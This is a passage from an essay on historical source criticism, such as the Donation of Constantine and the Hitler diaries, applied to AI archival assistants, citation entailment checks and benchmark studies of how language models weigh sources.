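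The modest reading is therefore defensible, provided that somebody assesses the sources and nobody takes a pass as a sign of their quality. Xu and colleagues found that a pass was not a sign of source quality in Google's summaries. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a larger study of citations, *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from online expert communities to ten models with web search and scored 761,495 of the resulting citations. They rated how faithfully each sentence reflected its source and whether that type of source suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one.

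The sentence distorted its source in 30.6 per cent of citations, and the source was unsuitable in 27.1 per cent. The paper's figures imply that at least 28 per cent of the citations that passed on faithfulness came from unsuitable sources, about the same share as among all citations. Passing the faithfulness check was therefore almost no evidence that a source was suitable (the likelihood ratio was close to 1). Some models did well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0 per cent of the time but distorted its sources 42.3 per cent of the time, while a Claude Haiku model distorted its sources 12.3 per cent of the time and chose unsuitable ones 30.1 per cent of the time.

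The study is a limited guide to archives, because Seo and colleagues rated types of web page and used a language model to classify them. Archives hold letters, rumours, petitions and official denials rather than personal blogs recommending medicines, but matching a sentence to a document is no more likely to show which sources deserve belief than it is on the web.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether readers keep to the modest meaning. In March 2024, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in its answers. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. In each group with citations, some people saw links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with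 one. The researchers report that even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did.

Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10 per cent, and a check could be as little as holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. People who checked also tended to trust the answer less, though the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or distrust made them check. The experiment didn't ask participants what they thought a citation meant. Still, people who trusted an answer more because of a link they hadn't opened were treating the link as a sign that the answer was reliable, which goes well beyond the linked page containing the claim.

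The field's terminology encourages readers to confuse support with truth. Onweller and colleagues use "factual accuracy" for the share of citations whose claims agree with the cited page. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a test of long machine-written analyses, calls its comparison of claims with nearby citations "industry-standard claim verification", though in ordinary English verifying a claim means establishing that it is true. By these standards, "No lives were lost" would count as accurate and verified based on a letter that barely raises its probability.

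Archives are more cautious about their assistants, but the warnings from Riksarkivet and the Luxembourg library concern what the assistant does with the documents. A reader could follow them carefully and still accept the harbour master's account without checking whether it is true.

The answers also drop the qualification that limits a claim to what its source says. The AIS test is whether a reader would accept "According to the letter, no lives were lost", but the assistant prints "No lives were lost" with a reference beside it. A developer who wants a passed check to mean only that the claim matches the source could have the assistant print the longer sentence, which is the one the check tested.

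## Whether the document is what it is taken to be

Even the longer sentence, "According to the letter, no lives were lost", assumes that the harbour master wrote such a letter, although only the 1890 copy survives.

### External criticism

Historians first check whether a document is what it is taken to be, a stage Langlois and Seignobos call external criticism. They establish who made the document, when and where, and how closely the surviving text matches what the author wrote. They then move to internal criticism, where they ask what the author meant and whether to believe it.

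How an editor works on the text depends on what survives. If the author's own manuscript exists, the editor only has to transcribe it exactly, though Langlois and Seignobos thought few people can do even this without mistakes. If several copies survive, the editor can compare them. The harbour master's letter is harder because it survives only as a single copy of a lost original, so the editor has to look for damage in the text itself.

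Some damage is easy to recognise. Copyists repeat syllables, skip them or divide words in the wrong place. One passage in Seneca's letters made no sense until the scholar Madvig pictured the lost original, written without spaces between words. The copyist had written *quidam et sapientiam* where Seneca meant *quid amet. Sapientiam*. Other damage leaves no trace. A copyist who deliberately changes a passage, or "corrects" a word he doesn't understand, usually produces a sentence that reads well. The words "no lives were lost" are clear, but that doesn't show they were in the original.

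A late copy can be accurate. Langlois and Seignobos rank a sixteenth-century manuscript that reproduces a good eleventh-century copy above a careless twelfth-century one. A conscientious clerk copying directly from the harbour master's letter in 1890 could have preserved its text perfectly.

The name on a document is only presumptive evidence of who wrote it. The forger Vrain-Lucas offered a collector letters signed by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and the collector believed they were genuine. To test an attribution, historians examine the document's handwriting, its language and the facts it mentions. For official documents they also use diplomatics, the study of the forms and standard phrases that particular offices used. A supposed charter of the Merovingian kings that lacks the usual phrases of their charters cannot be genuine. Historians also look for other evidence that the document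 existed. If nobody quoted a charter for centuries, and the only scholar who ever saw it was a known fraud, it is probably modern.

To test the harbour master's letter, a historian would look for words that nobody used in 1847, search the port's records for a note of outgoing mail, and find out who wanted a copy in 1890. The *Gazette* reported, on the harbour master's word, that the fire started in the tar store, so he probably did say this in 1847, whether or not the letter is genuine. But the report covers only the fire's origin, so the copy is the only evidence that he denied any deaths. The letter's mention of the tar store doesn't prove it genuine either, because a forger in 1890 could have read the *Gazette*.

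### The Donation of Constantine

In the Donation of Constantine, the fourth-century Roman emperor hands the western half of his empire to the pope and announces that he will withdraw to Byzantium. An assistant that found the text could write:

> Constantine granted Rome, all of Italy and the western provinces to Pope Sylvester.

The text of the Donation of Constantine fully entails this sentence, and almost everyone accepted the document as genuine from the ninth to the fifteenth century. According to Christopher Coleman, editor and translator of *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922), at least ten popes cited it to support their power. Somebody forged it around the middle of the eighth century, about 400 years after Constantine.

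The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine as a forgery in 1440. He had a motive, since he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in dispute with the pope over Italian territory. Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same arguments about seven years earlier, but Valla's treatise was more thorough and convinced far more people.

Some of Valla's arguments concern language. In the Donation, Constantine makes his decision together with "all our satraps". Satraps were Persian governors, and Valla asked what they were doing in Rome. The document also places the pope above the bishop of Constantinople, but later says Constantine is still planning to build a city in his own name at Byzantium. A writer of Constantine's time is unlikely to have ranked the bishop of a city that did not yet exist.

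Other arguments are historical. A transfer of half an empire should have left traces, but the records show Constantine ruling the West until the end of his reign and never mention Sylvester ruling it. Barbarians took Italy from emperors, not from popes, and nobody has found coins that Sylvester issued as its ruler. A modern summary, *The Donation of Constantine*, notes that some of this is an argument from silence, though the lack of coins strengthens it. It also points out that one of Valla's arguments, that Constantine had made his gifts to an earlier pope, relied on another forged document. Valla took that document to be genuine, but his conclusion still holds because his other arguments don't depend on it.

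Later scholars also used language to date the forgery. Coleman lists words typical of eighth-century Italy, such as *banda* for military standards and *synclitus* for the senate. Several match the usage of the papal chancery under Paul I, pope from 757 to 767, and one passage closely resembles a letter Paul wrote in 757. Valla could not have used all of this evidence. He worked from an abridged text in Gratian's *Decretum*, a medieval collection of church law, and *synclitus* does not appear there. An abridgement, or a program that cuts a document into passages, can remove the signs of a forgery and leave its main claim intact.

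The Donation is still a valuable source for its own time. Coleman thinks the forger wanted legal backing for the shift of control in Italy from the emperor in Constantinople to the pope, which had already happened. The document therefore supports the sentence "In the eighth century, someone close to the papacy wanted legal grounds for papal rule in Italy", even though it doesn't entail that sentence. It entails the sentence about Constantine but gives almost no support for it.

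### Provenance and the Hitler diaries

Provenance has two meanings. For a single document, it is the history of who made it, who kept it, and which copies led to the one the reader has. Archivists also use the word for the rule that records created by the same body stay together. Under this rule, the harbour master's letter belongs with the rest of his office's correspondence, not in a new folder about fires.

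The rule preserves evidence that no single page contains. An insurer's enquiry about casualties might come before the letter, and a correction might come after it. A historian who wants to know how common fatal accidents were at the quay has to read the other pages of the burial register. A retrieval system works against this rule because the model receives only the passages that the search selected, although the reference number may lead a reader back to the file.

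In April 1982, two journalists from the German magazine *Stern* showed several sheets, apparently in Hitler's handwriting, to Josef Henke, the archivist responsible for Nazi party records at the West German Federal Archives. Henke recalls in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* that the sheets came "without any registry context". Because nothing connected them to a government department or party agency, he could not check them against history, and he advised *Stern* to consult handwriting and scientific experts. The journalists did not tell him about the Hitler diaries, which eventually ran to some sixty volumes. A forger named Konrad Kujau had written both the sheets and the diaries.

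A handwriting comparison needs standards, which are samples that the examiner knows to be genuine. According to Harris's *Selling Hitler*, *Stern* sent two papers for testing and seven standards to Ordway Hilton, an American examiner who couldn't read the documents' language. Three of the standards were photocopies of genuine documents from the Federal Archives. The other four came from the collection of Gerd Heidemann, the *Stern* reporter who had supplied the papers for testing, and Kujau had forged them as well as the test papers.

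Hilton noticed that the cross-stroke of the "A" in "Adolf" slanted downward in the photocopies but was horizontal in the other standards. He made little of this, perhaps because signatures change and the photocopied documents were at least four years older. He concluded that Hitler had written both test papers, partly because one signature matched those on Heidemann's photographs and on another of his papers. But Kujau had forged all of these matching signatures. The match was at least as probable if Kujau had written the test paper as if Hitler had, so it did not support Hitler's authorship. Hilton may have compared the signatures accurately, but the comparison could not show who had written either set.

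A West German police examiner who had five genuine originals and no forged standards still declared three of the papers genuine with a probability "bordering on certainty", so false standards were not the only problem. He had only a small sample and seems to have hurried. Kenneth Rendell later made a more systematic comparison and found that the capital E, H and K in one diary differed strikingly from Hitler's, as HuffPost reports.

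*Stern* announced the diaries on 22 April 1983. Some entries concerned Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who flew to Britain in 1941, on his own initiative according to most historians. In the entry for 22 July 1939, Hess has told Hitler that the flight would need a special plane and that he is already working on the plans. An assistant could cite the entry for this sentence:

> In July 1939, Hess told Hitler that he was working on plans for a special plane.

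The entry fully entails it, and no amount of rereading the entry would reveal the problem.

Henke insisted on seeing whole volumes instead of loose sheets, and he and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, examined three of them separately. They found mention of a law that nobody had issued and of a title for the justice minister that came into official use four months after the entry's date. In another entry, Hitler urges President Hindenburg not to spare the man condemned for burning the Reichstag, although government records showed that Hindenburg had refused mercy three days earlier.

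Four more volumes settled the matter within hours. Kujau had taken much of his material from the Nazi party newspaper and from a postwar edition of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus, and repeated many of their mistakes. Langlois and Seignobos also use shared errors to work out how manuscripts are related, since copyists who work independently don't all make identical ones. Kujau added errors of his own. Domarus records a telegram in which Hitler congratulated a general, Ritter von Epp, on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. Kujau reversed it, so that Epp congratulated Hitler on the same anniversary, which would mean Hitler had enlisted two years before he was born. Laboratory tests showed that the paper, binding and ink were also too recent.

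The loose sheets had passed as genuine, but the volumes failed within days of a proper examination. Only the volumes gave Henke enough dates, titles and events to compare with other records. That context doesn't fully explain the different results, because the tests also differed.

### From the original to the answer

A document in an archival assistant goes through more steps than the papers *Stern* sent to its experts. The table shows what each step could do to the harbour master's letter.

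| Step | What it can change | What might happen to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Original to copy | Words and whole lines | The copyist omits "so far as I know" before "no lives were lost". |
| Copy to scan | Margins, faint ink, the back of the sheet | Nobody scans the back, which has the note "copied 1890". |
| Scan to recognised text | Letters, numbers, word divisions | "Tar store" becomes "bar store". |
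| Recognised text to passage | Headings, signatures, neighbouring text | The passage starts after the date and stops before the signature. |
| Passage to answer | Qualifications and attributions | The assistant writes "Nobody died in the fire." |

An entailment check tests only the last step, from the passage to the answer. If the copyist dropped "so far as I know", the answer matches the passage and the check won't detect the omission.

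Developers usually measure text recognition by the character error rate:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of characters that the software substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of characters in the correct text. Even a small error rate can put mistakes in many sentences. "No lives were lost" has 18 characters, including spaces. If the software has a 1 per cent chance of getting each character wrong, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all 18 right is 0.99^18, or about 83 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of error, that falls to about 40 per cent. Real errors cluster on stained pages and in difficult handwriting, so the average rate for a collection is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one document. The rate also gives every character the same weight, so changing "tar" to "bar" counts the same as losing a comma.

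Losing words and inventing them affect evidential support very differently. In the earlier example of the candid official, a copy that contained a denial of deaths had a likelihood ratio of 6.5. Suppose software reproduces the denial with a probability of 0.9 when the copy contains it and produces one with a probability of 0.001 when it doesn't. The archive loses one such denial in ten, but the ratio stays at about 6.5, so the denials that remain are almost as strong as evidence as before. Now suppose the software also fills unclear passages with plausible wording, which raises the probability of producing a denial when the copy has none from 0.001 to 0.05. The ratio falls to 4.9.

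Transcription with language models calls for caution because they can guess an unclear word from its context. They may make fewer mistakes overall, but their mistakes can resemble those of copyists who corrected what they didn't understand. The resulting text reads well, so both readers and entailment checks are likely to miss the mistakes.

The labels on a passage can also mislead. The European Parliament's system, for example, stores a year with each passage. The harbour master's letter has two relevant years. If the archive enters 1847, the assistant may present the letter as a contemporary document without mentioning the copy. If it enters 1890, a search for documents from 1847 will not return the letter.

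### Attaching the right context to a name

Labels and context also determine whom a passage is about, as the case of the two Gustave Simons showed. Chen and Zhang (2026) studied this in *When Names Cross Scripts*, using sources on the Mongol world. In these sources, one person's name can look quite different in different scripts, and two people can share the same name, as do the two historical figures who both appear as Oghul Qaimish.

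In their benchmark, a model labels pairs of names from the sources "same", "different" or "ambiguous", according to whether they refer to the same person. For 108 pairs in the main test, the researchers also wrote short descriptions, each tied to a particular name in a particular source, with details such as dates, offices, relatives and places. They tested the names alone, the names with the correct descriptions, and the descriptions alone. In three shuffled versions, they attached descriptions of other people to the names.

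The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Ambiguous" always counts as wrong, and the last column shows how often the models chose it in the shuffled versions.

| Model | Names only | Names and correct descriptions | Descriptions only | Names and shuffled descriptions | "Ambiguous" when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 13.9–16.7 | 80.6–85.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 11.1–22.2 | 77.8–88.0 |
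| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6 | 99.1 | 92.6 | 0.9–4.6 | 92.6–96.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 49.1–50.0 | 2.8–6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 88.0 | 94.4 | 57.4–63.9 | 0 |

The correct descriptions made a large difference to most of the models. The five models gave no correct answers on five pairs of different people with identical names when they had only the names. With the descriptions, they gave 24 correct answers out of 25, and the other answer was "ambiguous".

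The shuffled results don't show that models can detect a passage attached to the wrong person, because the prompt included a warning that the descriptions belonged to other people. The GPT models scored low mostly because they sensibly declined to decide. More worryingly, Gemini gave a definite answer more than 93 per cent of the time despite the warning, and was right only about half the time. If an archive's system had attached the wrong label to a passage, nobody would know to warn the model. Chen and Zhang propose a blind version of the test, which would be much closer to that situation.

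Adding names sometimes led Qwen, the smallest model, to merge two different people despite correct descriptions. All 13 of its errors with names and correct descriptions were of this kind, and it had kept ten of those pairs apart when given only the descriptions. The overall drop in accuracy from 94.4 to 88.0 per cent could be due to chance, but this kind of error would combine two men named Gustave Simon into one.

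The high scores with correct descriptions come from favourable conditions. Chen and Zhang chose pairs with good evidence on both sides and summarised it themselves, whereas an assistant has to find the evidence in long and damaged documents. They also had to rebuild an early version of the benchmark because it reused one description for every mention of a person, which let a model recognise a matching pair from the repeated text without any historical reasoning. They fixed this by tying each description to the source of the particular name, which applies the archivist's concept of provenance to a single line.

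### Provenance as the archive's job

A developer could reply that all of this is the archive's job. Archivists have the physical document, know how it reached them and can have its ink tested, while a citation metric has only text. The diaries affair supports this view. The Federal Archives announced the forgery two weeks after *Stern* announced the diaries, and Henke admitted that the scholarly task was not very difficult. Having a classifier decide again whether a document is genuine each time it is cited would be wasteful and probably unreliable.

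However, a document in an archive isn't necessarily what it purports to be. The Federal Archives now hold the forged diaries, which their president, Michael Hollmann, calls "peculiar testimonies to contemporary German history", according to Dawn. They belong there as evidence about the 1980s. But suppose a system indexed the entry for 22 July 1939 under that date and left out the archive's description of it as a forgery. The sentence about Hess's plane would pass the entailment check, with a real archival reference and a working link, but the reader wouldn't be told that the archivists had identified the entry as a forgery.

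The developer is therefore right about who should judge authenticity, but the metric can still test a sentence against the archive's description of the document as well as against the text. If the description reads "forged by Konrad Kujau", even a simple checker should reject the sentence about Hess. If it reads "copy of 1890, original lost", the checker could flag an answer that presents the harbour master's letter as an original. If no archivist has examined the document, a pass would leave its authenticity open.

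## Whether the document's author should be believed

If the harbour master's original letter were found, in his own handwriting, and matched the 1890 copy word for word, we would know that he wrote "no lives were lost", but he could still have been wrong. Langlois and Seignobos complain that the word "authentic", which historians borrowed from the courts, makes this easy to forget. It means only that a document's origin is certain, but people who call a document authentic start to feel that it would be presumptuous to doubt its contents.

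Historians use internal criticism to decide whether to believe an author. They ask what the author meant, whether he could have known it, whether he had a reason to mislead, and what his readers and the type of document required of him. Langlois and Seignobos want historians to begin with distrust rather than wait until two documents conflict. They also want historians to judge each statement separately, including the date, seller, buyer and price in a deed of sale. The harbour master wrote in his letter that the fire began in the tar store and that nobody died, and he may have been right about one and wrong about the other.

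### What the author meant

The meanings of words vary by period, region and writer. The Latin *suffragium* meant a vote in classical texts and help in medieval ones. The French historian Fustel de Coulanges transformed the study of the Merovingian period by re-examining about a hundred words.

If the harbour master was reporting on the port's employees, he may have written "No lives were lost" to mean that nobody on the payroll had died. If merchants hired the three labourers by the day, he could have written the sentence honestly while knowing about their deaths.

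To settle this, a historian would need the rest of the letter and probably others by the same man. Langlois and Seignobos call this the rule of context, which forbids using a phrase from a text before reading the whole text. A language model given a 300-token passage can follow the rule only if the document is very short.

### Knowledge and motive

"No lives were lost" is a conclusion about everyone who was at the warehouse, not something a witness could see. The harbour master could reach it only by counting people or asking someone who had. Langlois and Seignobos put statements of this kind in the same class as the number of dead in a battle, which writers often guess. The harbour master may have had a list of the port's men, but day labourers might not have been on it. He wrote only two days after the fire, so his memory was fresh, but he had little time to learn who was missing. The labourers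 were buried on the day he wrote and the day after.

The document's author may have relied on a foreman. If so, the historian has to ask whether the foreman knew the facts and reported them honestly. A general who describes a battle is mostly repeating what his officers told him, and they may be repeating somebody else. Langlois and Seignobos admit that historians can rarely trace such a chain back to the person who saw the event, because they lack the documents.

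If the harbour master was responsible for the warehouse, the port's owners would have blamed him for any deaths, so he had a reason to deny them. But Langlois and Seignobos warn against assuming that an author saw his interests as we would. Charles IX of France falsely boasted of having organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, though a modern reader would expect him to deny any part in it. The harbour master may have cared more about the port's trade than about his job, or thought the deaths of labourers too unimportant to hide.

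His position affects the statement about the tar store differently. If he was responsible for storing the tar safely, naming the tar store was an admission, and people seldom invent admissions. If a tenant ran the tar store, naming it shifted the blame. A historian who found the lease would therefore have reason to believe the statement either more or less than before, although its wording had not changed.

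Fear of discovery can keep an author honest even when he has a stake in the matter. Anyone in the town could have heard about three funerals, so a false denial to a local reader would have been foolish. The same lie would have been safer in a letter to a ministry in the capital, so the historian needs to know who received the letter.

The type of document also matters, because people who fill in official forms often write what is expected. Langlois and Seignobos note that a signature on the minutes of a meeting shows that the signatory agreed to them, not that he was present. Certain medieval churchmen declared themselves unworthy of office when elected, and historians long took this for humility, until comparison with other elections showed that the refusal was a convention. If harbour masters ended every accident report with "no lives were lost", the phrase would be weak evidence that nobody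 died in this fire.

Readers can't answer any of these questions from the letter's tone. They often think they can recognise sincerity, but Langlois and Seignobos point out that a habitual liar may sound more convinced than an honest man who is unsure. Precise details don't prove accuracy either, since a writer can invent them or take them from another event. Langlois and Seignobos hold that no outward feature of a text shows that its author was honest or well informed.

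Some facts are hard to get wrong or not worth lying about. If the letter is genuine, it is excellent evidence that the port had a tar store, because the harbour master mentioned the store in passing, his reader could easily have known whether it existed, and he had nothing to gain by inventing it.

### Evidence that nobody meant to leave

Incidental details of this kind led Bloch to divide historical evidence in two. Some comes from authors who set out to inform readers, as Herodotus did when he wrote his history so that great deeds would not be forgotten. The rest comes from people who had no such purpose. Egyptians placed guides to the afterlife in tombs for the dead to recite, and a monastery kept a papal exemption to show any bishop who interfered. Bloch called the people behind such evidence "witnesses in spite of themselves", and thought that historians had rightly come to rely on them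 more and more. Older histories of Rome drew mainly on writers such as Livy and Suetonius, while modern ones rest largely on inscriptions, papyri and coins.

Unintentional evidence can still be unreliable. Bloch points out that there are many forged papal documents, and that ambassadors' reports and business letters are not always truthful. Their writers were not trying to deceive posterity, which protects a historian against that kind of distortion only, because they may have deceived somebody else. If a merchant cheated his partner with a false letter in 1847, a historian who believes the letter makes the same mistake as the partner.

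The burial register in the warehouse case is unintentional evidence about the fire, because the clerk was recording burials. That is a good reason to trust the names and dates. The words "killed by accident at the quay" need more care. The clerk probably didn't see the deaths and learned the cause from someone else, perhaps a relative or the labourers' employer. An employer who feared an inquiry would have had a reason to call the deaths accidental.

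The harbour master's letter is harder to classify. It resembles the merchants' correspondence that Bloch counts as unintentional evidence, because the harbour master wasn't writing for the public or future historians. But he certainly meant his reader to believe that nobody had died. It therefore seems better to classify each use of a document as intentional or unintentional than to classify the whole document. The letter is intentional evidence about casualties, but unintentional evidence about how port officials wrote to their superiors.

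Bloch reads even deliberate histories for what they reveal about their writers and the times they lived in. The duc de Saint-Simon's memoirs contain much false news about the reign of Louis XIV, but they show how a great nobleman at court thought. At least three quarters of the early medieval lives of saints teach us nothing solid about the saints, yet they are invaluable on how people lived and thought when the authors wrote them.

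### Trust by default or only for a reason

Philosophers have long argued about how much distrust of testimony is reasonable. They mostly agree that testimony is a source of knowledge. In *Testimony*, Gelfert (2018) recalls that David Hume called reasoning from it "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than any other kind. But philosophers disagree about when a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker.

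The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two main positions. Reductionists, whose tradition goes back to Hume, require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons can't rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who include the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid and more recently C. A. J. Coady, think we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Such a reason, which philosophers call a defeater, could be evidence that the speaker is lying or that the statement is unlikely to be true.

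Some reductionists look for evidence that people in general tend to tell the truth. Coady objects that nobody could collect that evidence without relying on testimony. To check what Alice told me, I ask Bill, and to check Bill, I ask Carly. I can also personally confirm only a tiny share of what I have heard about medicine or history. Elizabeth Fricker adds that testimony is too varied to judge as a whole, since the same friend may be reliable about her taste in music and unreliable about politics.

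Fricker holds that a hearer needs reasons to trust a particular speaker on the subject and occasion in question. Critics reply that this standard is too strict. A traveller in a foreign city seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to a hotel, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Small children learn from their parents before they could have checked their parents' record. Fricker has therefore suggested that adults need positive reasons but young children do not.

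The usual objection to default trust is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey describes a case in which someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It is written in what looks like English and reports that tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report but no reason to believe it either, so believing it seems irrational.

Historians are closer to Fricker than to Reid, at least when they write as historians. Langlois and Seignobos allow that an author's statement creates a presumption, but they want a further reason before a historian repeats it as fact. Bloch recommends the same habit for everyday life in *Critique historique et critique du témoignage* (1950). He advises anyone who hears that a friend has done something foolish to ask for the teller's sources, which sometimes turn out to be only his imagination.

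Historians have two reasons to follow a stricter rule than travellers. A traveller who gets bad directions soon finds out, while a historian can't go back to 1847 to check. The historian also has to persuade other people, and personal trust in a witness gives them no reason to agree. Still, no historian can fully meet the reductionists' requirement, because anyone who tests the harbour master's letter against the burial register is relying on the clerk who kept the register. Historians ask for a reason to believe each statement, but they accept reasons that depend on other testimony.

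In the warehouse case, both positions lead to doubt. The harbour master was responsible for the building, and the register lists three labourers who died at the quay. A follower of Reid would treat these facts as defeaters, while a follower of Fricker would see too little reason to trust the letter in the first place. The two would disagree if only the letter survived and nobody knew its author's job. Reid's default rule would then allow a reader to believe that everyone lived.

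That freedom is risky when software selects what the reader sees, because a reader who is never shown the register has no defeater to consider. Some non-reductionists add that hearers must stay alert for defeaters, which means that someone who relies on an archival assistant should at least find out whether it searched for any.

### Whether models use what they know about a source

An assistant could help here if its language model weighed what it knew about each author. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this on 13 models with 500 invented scenarios. In the most relevant test, two sources make conflicting reports, one supporting state A and the other state B. One source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then exchange the two records and leave everything else alone. The effect of this reliability swap is

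Δ = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

The table gives results for seven models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. A model scores 100 percentage points if its choice always follows the better record, and 0 if its choices don't change. In a separate request, the researchers asked each model which source had the better record. The last column shows how much the order of the reports in the prompt changed the choice, in either direction.

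| Model | Identified the better source (%) | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of order in the prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 |

All seven models could identify the better source almost every time, but Qwen3.8-27B ignored the difference, while GPT-6 Sol always followed the better source. The order of the reports influenced Qwen3.5-27B far more than the sources' records did.

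Zhang and colleagues treat neither choice as correct, because the scenarios do not establish the truth. But if past accuracy is a guide to present accuracy, one source is right seven times in eight and the other half the time. With no other evidence, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the more accurate source, so GPT-6 Sol's choices are sensible and Qwen3.8-27B's are not.

The researchers also tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. Repeating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the swap effect for Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts in a ledger made no clear difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence to the ledger raised the effect to 64.4 points. Another 27B model reached 65.0. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never rose above 0.6. An archive could therefore include an author's position and record in the prompt and still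 have a model that doesn't use them.

Relying entirely on an author's track record would be a mistake in many archives. A harbour master who was right about tides and arrivals in seven letters out of eight could still lie about deaths he was responsible for. Langlois and Seignobos warn historians against approving an author once and then accepting everything he wrote. The scenarios include no such motive for lying, and real archives don't supply a neat count of an author's past successes. GPT-6 Sol's score therefore shows only that it uses a track record when it has one, which is not enough to show that it can judge a witness.

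An earlier test used cruder differences between sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. The instructions told the models to discard untrustworthy sources. The researchers set three tasks:

- **Ignoring a bad source.** The answer appears only in an unreliable document, so the model should decline to answer.
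- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give different answers.
- **Filtering a summary.** The model writes a factual summary and should leave out what only the unreliable document reports.

OpenAI's o3 repeated the answer from a piece of fan fiction 99.8 per cent of the time when it had no better source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this task, but still repeated the fan fiction 71 per cent of the time. When a reliable document gave a different answer, o3's error rate fell to between 3 and 8 per cent, depending on the document. In summaries, o3 used material from the fan fiction about half the time.

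The models could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini classified fan fiction as creative writing and not a factual source while planning its summary, but then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

These models are now old, and most of the documents were artificial. Gemini's error rate was 24 per cent on pairs of real news articles into which the researchers had inserted conflicting details, compared with 9 per cent on the artificial documents. The newer results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models now use a better source about as reliably as they recognise it, while others still do not. The difference between the first two tasks is still worrying for archives, because o3 mostly rejected a bad source when it had a good one beside it, but historians often have only one document.

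A third study, *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving examinations in history from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 96.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2, while the human average was 44.1. Every model placed at or above the 94th centile of the students.

Trzoss and colleagues read the answers that had scored zero and found a recurring mistake, which they call source decontextualization. The model reasons from a source's claims about the world without examining who wrote the source and when. One question presented two fragments of a chronicle and asked which described the later events. Six of the eight models scored zero on all three attempts. According to the researchers, these models compared the contents of the fragments and neglected the author's context.

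This example is weaker than it sounds, because candidates had to justify their answer with information from both fragments. Comparing the contents was therefore part of the task, and the models may simply have compared them badly. In another question, closer to source criticism, candidates had to say which of three documents somebody had written first and were invited to use their own knowledge. Three models got full marks every time, GPT-5.4 succeeded once in three attempts, and the other four failed every time, although they had recognised the documents.

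The essay marks show why a high total can hide such failures. On some topics, the examiners expected candidates to dispute the statement in the question, at least in part. GPT-5.4 agreed with it in two thirds of its essays on those topics. Yet essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side. The examination papers and official answers are also available online, so the models may have seen them in training.

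### Why a citation check cannot register the author

Two letters might both contain the words "no lives were lost", one written by the harbour master and the other by an insurance inspector. The inspector had called the roll of everyone who worked at the warehouse, and he had nothing to gain from a false denial. A historian would give his letter far more weight. An entailment check has no basis for a different verdict, because it receives the same words in both cases and the passage contains none of these facts about the two men.

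A developer could add those facts to the passage, but the check would still not determine whether to believe the text. Suppose the letter reads, "As the man answerable for this warehouse, I can report that no lives were lost." The letter now shows the writer's motive, but the sentence "No lives were lost" still passes the check, as it should under the definition of entailment.

Better training on the usual human verdicts would not change this, because Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to ignore whether a document was trustworthy. If a checker rejected the sentence because the harbour master had a reason to lie, its verdict would differ from those raters' verdicts, and its developers would count that as an error.

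## When agreement between documents counts as corroboration

A historian who doubts the harbour master's account can look for another report of the same event, but a second report corroborates the first only if it doesn't derive from it. According to the harbour master's letter, the *Gazette* and the *Courier*, the warehouse fire started in the tar store. The value of their agreement depends on whether one could have been wrong without the others.

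### Independence if the claim is true and if it is false

Let H be the claim that the fire began in the tar store, and let E1 and E2 be two reports that it did. The reports are independent with respect to H if both of these equations hold:

P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

P(E1 and E2 | not H) = P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | not H)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives equations of the same form for the presence and absence of a common cause. Here the common cause would be the fire's real origin. Once we know where the fire began, learning of one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Philosophers say the common cause "screens off" one report from the other. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, finds a condition of this kind in the work of Elliott Sober, Wesley Salmon and many others who think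 agreement between witnesses has special value.

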